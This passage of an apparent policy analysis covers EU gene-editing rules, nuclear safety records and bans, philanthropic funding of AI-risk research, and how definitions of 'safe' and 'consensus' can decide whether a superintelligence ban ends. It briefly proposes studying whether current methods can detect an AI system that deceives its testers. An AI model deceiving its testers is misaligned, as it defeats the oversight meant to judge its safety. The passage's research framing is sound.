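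The law creates two categories of plants. Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from GM law once officials have verified this (European Commission, *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*). Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization and a GM label. Member states may ban their cultivation, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). The French news service Inf'OGM, a critic of the law, argues that in practice the law deregulates the vast majority of the "new GMOs" that companies have announced.

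At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter category 1 (European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026)). Those are the two traits on which the National Academies had the most evidence. Older GM crops such as NK603, which contain genes from other species, also stay under the 2001 rules. The health evidence alone doesn't easily explain why the law is strictest with the traits that scientists have studied most. Parliament may well have had good reasons to do with pesticide use and resistant weeds, but those reasons don't show that the food is unsafe.

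### Nuclear power's safety record

Researchers compare energy sources by the number of deaths each one causes per terawatt-hour of electricity it produces. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the EU use in a year. Our World in Data, a research group based at Oxford, includes deaths from both accidents and air pollution in its estimates.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
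| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure depends on how many deaths are attributed to the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. In 2005, a UN-backed forum projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. The higher estimate and the roughly 2,300 deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation add up to about 18,300. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even this total is about 0.18 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about one-fifteenth of the rate for gas.

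The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, studied the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. In its 2021 report, UNSCEAR documented no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and considered any future rise in cancer unlikely to be detectable. Doctors had found many thyroid cancers in local children, but UNSCEAR thought this was probably because very sensitive screening had picked up small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

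A risk can be too small to detect without being zero, and much of the argument about nuclear safety is about this difference. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small. Under the usual estimate, each sievert of radiation adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer, so one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) adds 0.005 points. If a million people each received one millisievert, the model would predict 50 extra deaths. But about 200,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by 400 in either direction, so no study of those people could confirm the 50 deaths or rule them out.

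A campaigner can therefore multiply a tiny dose by a huge population and announce thousands of deaths, while a company can truthfully say that nobody has observed them. UNSCEAR advises against this calculation for doses at or below natural background levels. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States supports the model, finding that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even at fairly low doses. The French academies of science and medicine had argued in 2005 that the model exaggerates low-dose risks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its use of the model, and a change made under that order would be hard to present as purely scientific.

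Relying on the model can also lead governments to cause serious harm to avoid small radiation risks. Under the model, a dose of 50 millisieverts adds about 0.25 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. Fukushima prefecture has linked about 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, equal to about 1.4% of the 160,000 people evacuated there. The comparison is rough because most of the dead were elderly and some deaths had more to do with the tsunami than the reactors. For frail hospital patients, though, the evacuation was probably more dangerous than the radiation.

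### The Joint Research Centre's assessment

In 2021 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, assessed whether nuclear power belonged on the EU's list of environmentally sustainable investments. It found no science-based evidence that nuclear energy did more harm to health or the environment than other electricity sources already on the list. It also judged that burying high-level waste deep underground was an appropriate and safe solution.

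Two expert groups reviewed the report. Specialists in radiation protection broadly endorsed it. The Commission's committee on health and environmental risks was more critical and pointed out that doing no more harm than another technology is not the same as meeting the legal test of doing no significant harm. It also doubted that European regulation could deal with damage from uranium mining abroad.

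Germany's federal office for nuclear waste thought the report had not taken severe accidents or the burden on future generations seriously enough. It noted that no country yet had a working repository for high-level waste. Critics also questioned the centre's independence because it began as a nuclear research body under the 1957 Euratom treaty. The German office was not neutral either, since it worked for a government committed to leaving nuclear power. Its objection about waste was still sound, because the centre was relying on models and experiments to predict that repositories would work for many thousands of years.

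The Commission added nuclear power to the list in 2022, on conditions that included a plan to have a high-level waste repository operating by 2050. Austria sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

### Bans, phase-outs and reversals

Germany first passed a law to phase out its reactors in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after Fukushima a few months later. It consulted two bodies in the spring of 2011. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, found German plants fairly robust and gave no reason to close them at once. An ethics commission that included church leaders and social scientists recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, because Germany had less risky ways to make electricity. Parliament approved the exit by 513 votes to 79, and the last three reactors closed in April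 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's early closure of nuclear reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost power. If they are right, Germany exchanged a small risk of a catastrophe for a near-certain harm that attracted much less attention.

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and again in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected a plan to bring it back. Denmark's parliament excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017 but let existing ones keep running. Australia banned nuclear power stations in the late 1990s, first through an amendment that smaller parties won in return for letting the government replace a research reactor near Sydney.

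Several governments began to reconsider nuclear power in 2025. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May, and Denmark announced a study of new reactor designs the same month. The Swiss government proposed in August to lift its ban, and in October the Italian cabinet sent parliament a bill to allow nuclear power again. Australian voters, however, defeated an opposition in May that had promised to build reactors at seven sites.

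Governments reversed these policies because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive and unreliable and because they wanted low-carbon power, not because of any new finding about radiation. They had come to see greater drawbacks in a ban, as California's legislators did when they reconsidered their moratorium.

### Did opponents block the science?

Opponents of GM crops destroyed some field trials, including one of Golden Rice in the Philippines in August 2013 and others in Europe and Australia. Seed companies also blocked research through their contracts. But neither side prevented the major reviews, and nuclear opponents had no way to stop UNSCEAR or the Joint Research Centre from publishing. Most governments that kept restrictions already had the assessments and decided on other grounds.

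Cost explains why companies built so few reactors even where they were legal. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 and France's Flamanville 3 each started up more than a decade late and cost several times the original estimate. But high costs don't explain bans, since there is no need to ban plants that no investor will fund. Nor do they explain why Germany closed existing reactors that were fairly cheap to run. Opponents may also have raised costs by pressing for stricter rules and suing over permits, so cost and obstruction are not fully separate explanations.

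Waste is a better explanation in the case of nuclear power, because the evidence on it had a real gap that the German office could point to without exaggerating. But waste can't explain why Switzerland, which also has waste to bury, banned new reactors while letting the old ones keep producing more waste.

The dates suggest that accidents mattered a great deal. Both Italian votes and Germany's reversal came soon after a meltdown. But Denmark acted a year before Chernobyl, and Australia more than a decade after it. GM food had no accident of its own, but it reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government, after years of insisting that beef was safe, admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. This gave Europeans a recent reason to distrust official reassurance about food.

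Many opponents of GM crops say their real concern is that a few companies will control the seed supply. Golden Rice offers a rough test of this, because public institutes developed it and poorer farmers can grow it without paying royalties. Greenpeace and the Filipino farmers' network MASIPAG still challenged it in court. Corporate control of seeds may matter to many people, but removing it didn't satisfy the most active opponents, some of whom feared that Golden Rice would open the way for other GM crops.

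The best evidence suggests that values drove the general public's opposition to GM food. The European Commission reports surveys from 1996 and 2000, before and after the moratorium began. Between the two surveys, Europeans came to see GM food as less useful and less morally acceptable, but their view of its risks stayed the same. If manufactured doubt about safety had turned them against it, perceived risk should have risen. The surveys cover only four years, and people may already have been worried in 1996, but the results are evidence against the claim that scaremongering was the main cause.

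Manufactured doubt mattered most in Kenya, where one weak study helped start a ban that lasted nearly ten years. Kenya was also one of the few places where the law required proof of safety.

### Which restrictions depended on experts

| Restriction | What was supposed to end it | Did it depend on expert agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU moratorium on GM approvals, 1998–2004 | New rules on labelling and tracing | No |
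| National bans on approved GM crops before 2015 | A vote by EU governments after scientific advice | Only as advice |
| National opt-outs from growing GM crops, 2015 | The government's own decision | No |
| Kenya's import ban, 2012 | Enough information to show that GM food is safe | Nearly, but with no judge or threshold |
| Philippine order on Golden Rice, 2024 | Proof of safety and legal compliance | Partly, with agencies and judges deciding |
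| Nuclear bans and phase-outs in Germany, Italy, Denmark, Switzerland and Australia | A new law or political decision | No |

Most of these cases are therefore poor evidence about how a consensus condition would work, because the governments involved never adopted one. Germany, for example, closed its reactors without having promised to keep them if experts called them safe.

Kenya and the Philippines are better comparisons, and they give some support to the critics. Both placed the burden of proof on those who wanted the technology without defining how much proof would be enough. Kenya kept its ban through years of reassuring reviews and lifted it only when a drought and a new president made GM maize attractive. But two cases are a small sample, and neither law required anyone to count experts. A Kenyan law that set a date for a review and named a panel might well have ended the ban soon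 after G-TwYST reported in 2018.

The 2015 opt-outs suggest that letting opponents refuse a technology openly on moral or economic grounds can also protect a safety review. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly requires public support as well as scientific consensus. If a law separated the decision about safety from the decision about whether to accept the technology, opponents who care mostly about jobs or human dignity would have less reason to dispute the science.

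## Philanthropic money in AI risk research and the charge of pessimist capture

AI experts receive money from philanthropists as well as companies. A small group of very rich donors has spent well over $1 billion on addressing the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and critics say this money has pushed expert opinion towards alarm. If this charge of pessimist capture is right, experts the donors chose could keep a ban on superintelligence in force even after the evidence favoured lifting it.

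### The donors and what they pay for

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than all its grants in the field up to 2023, which Campos and Schiff put at $330 million in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

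Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the funder's giving across all causes at just over $1 billion in 2025, so AI received only about a third. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of that year's total came from donors other than her and Moskovitz.

The table combines the funder's 2026 announcements with older grants that Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

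| Recipient | What it does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research on making AI pursue its makers' goals | $160 million (2026) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Policy research | $97 million (by 2021) |
| Redwood Research | Research on keeping AI systems under control | Over $70 million for two years (2026) |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | $68 million for three years (2026) |
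| OpenAI | AI development, with the grant meant for safety work | $30 million (2017) |
| RAND Corporation | Policy research, here on AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million (2023) |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and campaigning | $5.2 million (2022) |

Very few people decide who gets this money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first speaking with its founder.

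Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is the main donor behind the smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave about $34 million in 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, which compiles such figures. FLI got most of its wealth from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who tracks this funding, values the gift at $665 million in a post that *Test Information Space* reproduces. FLI organized the Statement on Superintelligence and pays for doctoral fellowships in AI safety. Its money has therefore supported both a consensus condition and some of the experts who might have to judge whether anyone has met it.

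Some groups in this movement now campaign in public. FLI has funded 30 projects to make videos and other media about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI, which drafted the British superintelligence bill, paid for an episode of a popular science channel that drew 1.8 million views. The group reports on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

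Donors have also paid for staff inside government. Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Politico found that by October 2023 Horizon was paying fellows in the offices of the three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. US law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, so the effect of a placement can last well after it ends.

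### The argument that donors chose the experts

The charge of pessimist capture can hold even if nobody lied, because a philanthropist can be the sponsor in industrial selection. When Open Philanthropy began its AI programme in the mid-2010s, there were hardly any university courses or established careers in AI risk. According to Campos and Schiff, funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility. The funders paid for online courses, training schemes and forums that publish research without formal peer review. The people they trained went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A politician who consults experts on AI risk will therefore often hear from people whose careers began with a grant from someone who already thought the risk was serious.

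Horizon's hiring is a small example of how hard it is to tell whether such selection happens. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and said candidates need not share any worldview. Even without screening, people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to apply to a programme funded by a donor who shares that worry.

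Some researchers are also afraid to disagree. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico article, quotes a Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity who complained that the field had "skipped entirely over" research on whether the risk exists. The researcher stayed anonymous to avoid losing funding, as the American maize specialists did when they complained about seed companies. One case can't show how common this fear is, but the fear is a good reason to poll experts by secret ballot.

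In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the American public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited research by Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations, traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors and concluded that the movement is "top down". Sacks added that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

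Weiss-Blatt's map is useful evidence of where the money went, but Sacks's polling comparison is very weak because China and the United States differ in far more than their philanthropy. If donors had taught Americans to fear AI, Americans should fear existential risk, the risk donors talk about. Yet the Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Public opinion is also separate from expert opinion, where the donors spent most of their money for a decade.

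### Did extinction risk push out other harms?

Many academic critics care less about whether the alarm is justified than about the problems it draws attention away from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would probably focus on AI only once, so the choice of topic would matter a great deal. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argues in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing.

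Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the quality of the arguments in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which they found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, treated AI as if it were a person, and ignored the companies and infrastructure that any future AI would depend on. This is a fair reason to distrust parts of the academic literature. But the review left out blogs, books and reports, where most writing on the subject appears, and it did not compare papers by funder, so its findings are not evidence that funders influenced the arguments.

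Some evidence counts against the claim that one set of harms displaced another. Campos and Schiff find that government documents on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. In the keyword search by Chalkidis and Søgaard described earlier, researchers studied false information and discrimination more than any other harms. Neither finding shows what senators would have discussed in 2023 without Horizon's fellows, and one well-placed adviser can affect a bill without affecting the literature.

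### What the donors' defenders reply

The defenders' argument that the sums are small works only if the law defines the experts broadly. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 is about a thousandth of the $340 billion that companies spent on AI in 2021. That comparison is misleading because companies spend most of their money on building AI, while a sponsor who wants to shape a verdict only needs to fund the experts who give it. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $351 million would pay for about 1,170 of them. They would make up nearly 12% of a list of 10,000 AI scientists, which could block a 90% threshold if all of them were committed to answering "unsafe". They might be the majority of a list limited to people who study AI safety full time. In practice, some of the money buys computing time, and taking a grant doesn't commit a researcher to that answer.

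Another reply is that donors don't profit from alarm. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the organization or its grantees had financial motives. A donor who wants to know whether a danger is real has less reason to bury a reassuring result than a company with a product to sell. But donors with no financial motive can still be biased, because people can be as attached to their beliefs as to their investments.

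The careers of the best-known pessimists are a better defence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research they had mostly done before this money arrived. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since taken grants from several of the same donors, but he signed FLI's call for a pause in 2023, before those grants. Donors therefore can't have created either man's reputation. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award, dismisses the fear of extinction, and donors can choose which of the three to feature in their campaigns.

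Many people who aren't the donors' grantees also worry about AI risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. That figure is only a rough guide, because AI Impacts has received Open Philanthropy money and most of the researchers it contacted didn't reply. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account of effective altruism. Those employees depend on AI companies for their pay, although some may have entered the field through donor-funded training.

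People who take philanthropic money disagree with each other. Campos and Schiff trace a long dispute between those who think making AI safe is so hard that only a pause will do, and those who expect gradual progress and want to use AI systems to help with safety research. They also disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer or more dangerous, and whether Open Philanthropy should have given $30 million to OpenAI.

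This disagreement is real, but most of it is among people who agree that the risk is serious. It would matter at a later review of a ban, because someone who thinks the problem is tractable might accept evidence of progress that someone who thinks it is nearly hopeless would reject. Today both would probably vote "unsafe", and their disagreement about solutions doesn't show a sceptic how the field treats people who doubt the problem.

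### Donors with money in AI companies

Some of the donors have close ties to the companies whose technology they warn about. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn also invested early. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. People also move between the two organizations. Joe Carlsmith, who led the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's AI work, announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

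Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. He and Tuna moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. That removes most of the personal gain, but the charities that depend on the money still benefit if Anthropic does well.

Bass (2026) claimed in a September post that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion. He alleged that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cannot judge Anthropic independently because the organizations that support METR rely on those shares. He also alleged that the same money pays for ever louder warnings about AI.

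These two allegations point in opposite directions. Someone who wants Anthropic's shares to rise should want experts to call its models safe. Bass answers that alarm advertises the models and brings regulation that protects Anthropic from competitors. A licensing scheme could protect it in this way, and Raji also feared that licensing would entrench the largest companies. But the argument makes little sense for a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from selling what could be its most valuable product. If a ban can be lifted once experts agree that the technology is safe, a donor's shares are a reason to worry that it will be lifted when it shouldn't be.

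The donors' caution towards companies fits this reading. The forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* repeats campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many funders avoided public campaigns for a pause to keep their influence inside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies. Both are critics from the pessimist side, and neither has shown that a particular grant failed for this reason.

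The problem is likely to grow. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if OpenAI lists too. Stan (2026) observes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the market value of AI companies. Chen, who works in the field, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to it. A future review panel could therefore contain many experts whose grants came from AI fortunes, even if none had worked for an AI company.

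### Does the money predict the conclusions?

Critics have met part of the Carpenter–Moss standard. Intent is easy to show, because the donors say openly that they want to build a field, and Coefficient Giving considers creating new organizations part of its job. The donors also gave enough money to have had an effect. But nobody has shown that the money moved the experts' verdict away from what the evidence supported. Nor has anyone produced emails like Monsanto's, in which a donor asks a researcher to reach a particular conclusion.

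No one appears to have tested whether donor funding predicts conclusions about AI risk, as Barnes and Bero tested whether tobacco money predicted conclusions about passive smoking. Weiss-Blatt counted organizations and dollars, and Politico documented jobs and grants, but neither compared funded researchers with similar researchers who had no donor money.

Such a study could collect papers on one narrow question, such as whether current methods can detect an AI system that deceives its testers. Coders who didn't know who had funded each paper would rate how alarming its conclusion was and whether it went beyond the paper's own results. If 70% of donor-funded papers and 50% of the others reached alarming conclusions, the study would need about 90 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to separate company, government and philanthropic funding,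 because the papers without donor money could include work by employees of AI companies such as Google.

Donors may also fund people who were already alarmed, so to tell whether grants change people's views, researchers would need a record of each applicant's views before the decision. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, but only the funders have the files needed to make it.

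Allowing for prior views in this way can hide the effect that critics describe. Suppose 100 alarmed researchers and 100 sceptics apply for grants, and a donor funds 60 of the alarmed and 20 of the sceptics. Three years later, 90% of those with grants and 30% of those without are still in the field. That leaves 66 alarmed researchers and 42 sceptics. The alarmed share has risen from 50% to 61% without anyone changing their mind, so a study that compared each person's views before and after would find no effect.

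To detect selection, researchers would also have to track rejected applicants to see who left the field. To check whether the alarmed applicants simply had better proposals, independent reviewers, some sceptical and some worried, could score the proposals with the applicants' predictions about catastrophe removed. If sceptics with equally good proposals won fewer grants and left more often, the charge would have solid support. Researchers should run the same test on grants from AI companies.

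Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to an organized network of AI pessimists before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. If that is right, his resignation is weaker evidence that working at a frontier company alarms people. The resignation is also poor evidence that money caused his alarm, because he left two months before his shares vested. Ben Goertzel has prior views too, having spent decades trying to build human-level AI.

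The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may offer a cleaner test. Its charitable Future Fund collapsed too, and grantees faced demands to return money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Some AI safety researchers therefore lost their funding for a reason unrelated to AI. A study could examine whether their writing changed and whether they stayed in the field, and compare them with similar researchers whose donors stayed solvent. The comparison group would be essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave both groups another reason to change their minds.

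## Definitions of "safe", "consensus" and "superintelligence" that settle the outcome

Companies, rival industries and donors can influence a ban by changing who the experts are or what they believe. They can also change what the words in the law mean. *Strategic definition* is choosing a meaning for a term because it guarantees a particular verdict. It can happen when legislators draft a law, or years later when an agency or a court applies it.

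A definition decides the outcome if changing it, while keeping the evidence fixed, flips the verdict. Arguing over the wording is harmless if every reasonable definition gives the same verdict, but otherwise whoever picks the definition has a large say in whether the ban ends. In the Wisconsin dispute over one clean mine or two, the choice of definition might well have flipped the verdict.

An outcome that changes with the definition of "safe" doesn't prove bad faith, because a drafter has to define the word somehow and every definition will suit somebody. There is more reason for suspicion if the person who proposed the definition had already seen the evidence, or had argued for a different one when that was more convenient.

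### Nine experts and the meaning of "safe"

Suppose nine experts assess the same AI system. They put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, so the middle estimate is 1%. The ban ends if at least six of them call the system safe.

| Meaning of "safe" | Experts who say "safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0 of 9 | Ban stays |
| Risk below 0.1% | 2 of 9 | Ban stays |
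| Risk below 5% | 7 of 9 | Ban ends |
| Benefits exceed harms | 5 of 9 | Ban stays |
| No worse than existing systems | 9 of 9 | Ban ends |

In the fourth row, the assumptions are that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and that the system would otherwise save 160 million lives. The benefits exceed the harms if the risk of catastrophe is below about 2%. If the system would save 320 million lives, the limit rises to nearly 4%, seven experts say "safe" and the ban ends. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would greatly lower the limit.

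The last row assumes that each expert thinks the systems already in use are slightly riskier than the new one. Under that row's definition, all nine call the new system safe, including the one who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe.

A law could also combine the estimates instead of counting votes. If the experts' average estimate had to be below 2%, this system would pass on the median (1%) but fail on the mean (2.4%), because the two most worried experts pull the mean up. Unless the law specified which average to use, whoever did the calculation could choose the outcome.

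### From zero risk to self-certification in US food law

American food law has used definitions close to both ends of that table. Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, a food additive cannot be deemed safe at any dose, whatever its benefits, if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it.

Congress wrote a similar clause for colourings in 1960. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later tried to approve Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye, because the agency estimated that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most one in 19 billion. If all 240 million or so Americans had used the dye, the chance of a single extra cancer would have been about one in 80. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

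The best-known dispute was over saccharin, the only artificial sweetener on sale in the United States in 1977. A Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts of it, and the FDA proposed a ban. By the usual estimate, a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose. After a public outcry, Congress suspended the ban within months, ordered a warning label and kept renewing the suspension. Researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process in rats that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Congress had overridden the definition long before the science was settled, which would have turned out badly if saccharin had been dangerous.

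A zero-risk standard also gets stricter as measurement improves. Chemists learned to detect far smaller traces than they could in 1958, so more foods fell under the clause although its wording stayed the same. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. For cancer, regulators generally took this to mean a lifetime risk of no more than about one in a million. A residue in processed food with a risk of one in 10 million could therefore be illegal in 1995 and legal in 1997.

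Pesticide makers wanted that change, but there was also a safety reason for it. In 1987 the National Research Council had found that the zero standard could keep out new pesticides that were safer than the old ones still in use. The 1996 law also added protection for children, and the House passed it unanimously.

The Delaney Clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the FDA said doesn't occur in humans.

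The same 1958 law contains a much laxer rule that is a real consensus condition. An ingredient needs no FDA approval if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe for its intended use. The manufacturer may decide for itself that experts agree, without telling the FDA. Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined 451 of these decisions that companies had chosen to report between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm picked by the manufacturer made 13%, and expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the rest.

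Two companies with similar evidence can thus face very different requirements, depending on whether they call their ingredient an additive or a recognized safe substance. The FDA can step in later. Americans had been eating partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, for most of a century when the agency found in 2015 that experts no longer agreed they were safe.

"Substantial equivalence" is the food regulators' version of "no worse than existing systems". The OECD set out the idea in 1993. Regulators compare a genetically modified food with its ordinary counterpart and treat it as equally safe if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected in *Nature* in 1999 that nobody had said how much the two could differ and still count as equivalent. Defenders replied that the comparison was only a starting point for deciding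 what to test, and that hardly anyone had ever tested ordinary foods for safety either.

That defence is reasonable for maize, which people have eaten for thousands of years. It is much weaker for AI, because nobody has comparable experience with the systems that would serve as the baseline. Small increases in risk would also compound. If each new system is 5% riskier than the last and reviewers can't detect a 5% increase, they will find every system "no worse", but the twentieth new system will be about 2.7 times as risky as the original.

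### Who counts as an expert, and how many must agree

"Consensus" can be defined just as freely. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and a ban ends when 75% of the experts on an official list say "safe". Suppose also that 85% of the 500 company engineers say "safe", along with 60% of the 300 academics and 30% of the 200 full-time safety researchers. The ban ends if the list contains only the engineers, but stays if it contains everyone, because only 66.5% of all the experts say "safe". Each list is defensible, since the engineers know the systems best and the safety researchers have thought longest about how they fail.

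If consensus requires unanimity, the outcome depends heavily on how many experts vote. If each of 100 experts independently has a 99% chance of saying "safe", all of them will say it 37% of the time. With 1,000 experts, this happens about once in 23,000 attempts. An opponent of the technology could therefore make the ban nearly permanent by arguing that fairness requires giving more people a vote.

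The debate over human germline editing, which changes genes in embryos, eggs or sperm so that children inherit the change, shows what can happen when experts replace a consensus test. In December 2015 the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a gene-editing summit in Washington. The organizers concluded that using germline editing to produce a baby would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence has nearly the same structure, with one condition about safety and one about the public.

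Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies used a different test. It said clinical trials might be permissible, after much more research, if they met a list of criteria. For example, the editing would have to prevent a serious disease, and there would have to be no reasonable alternative. The committee wanted the public to take part in continuing reviews, but it did not ask society to agree first.

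No society reached a consensus in those 14 months, yet on the same evidence, the answer to whether a trial could go ahead without one changed from "no" to "perhaps, eventually". The committee had a decent reason for the change, because nobody can say when a whole society has agreed, but a regulator can at least check whether an alternative treatment exists. However, the change gave specialists more say in the decision, and most of the people who made it were specialists themselves.

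In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He claimed that the work met the Academies' criteria, but very few scientists agreed. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors can already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, and the edits didn't reproduce the natural gene variant that protects some people. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019.

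The criteria still let him argue that his work qualified. He could point out that HIV infection is a serious disease, and that washing sperm protects a child only at conception, not for life. He could not plausibly have claimed "broad societal consensus". A list of criteria is easier for an honest reviewer to check, but it is also easier for a determined scientist to interpret in his own favour. He had begun the pregnancy before outsiders could dispute his interpretation.

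### What a consensus among invited contributors shows

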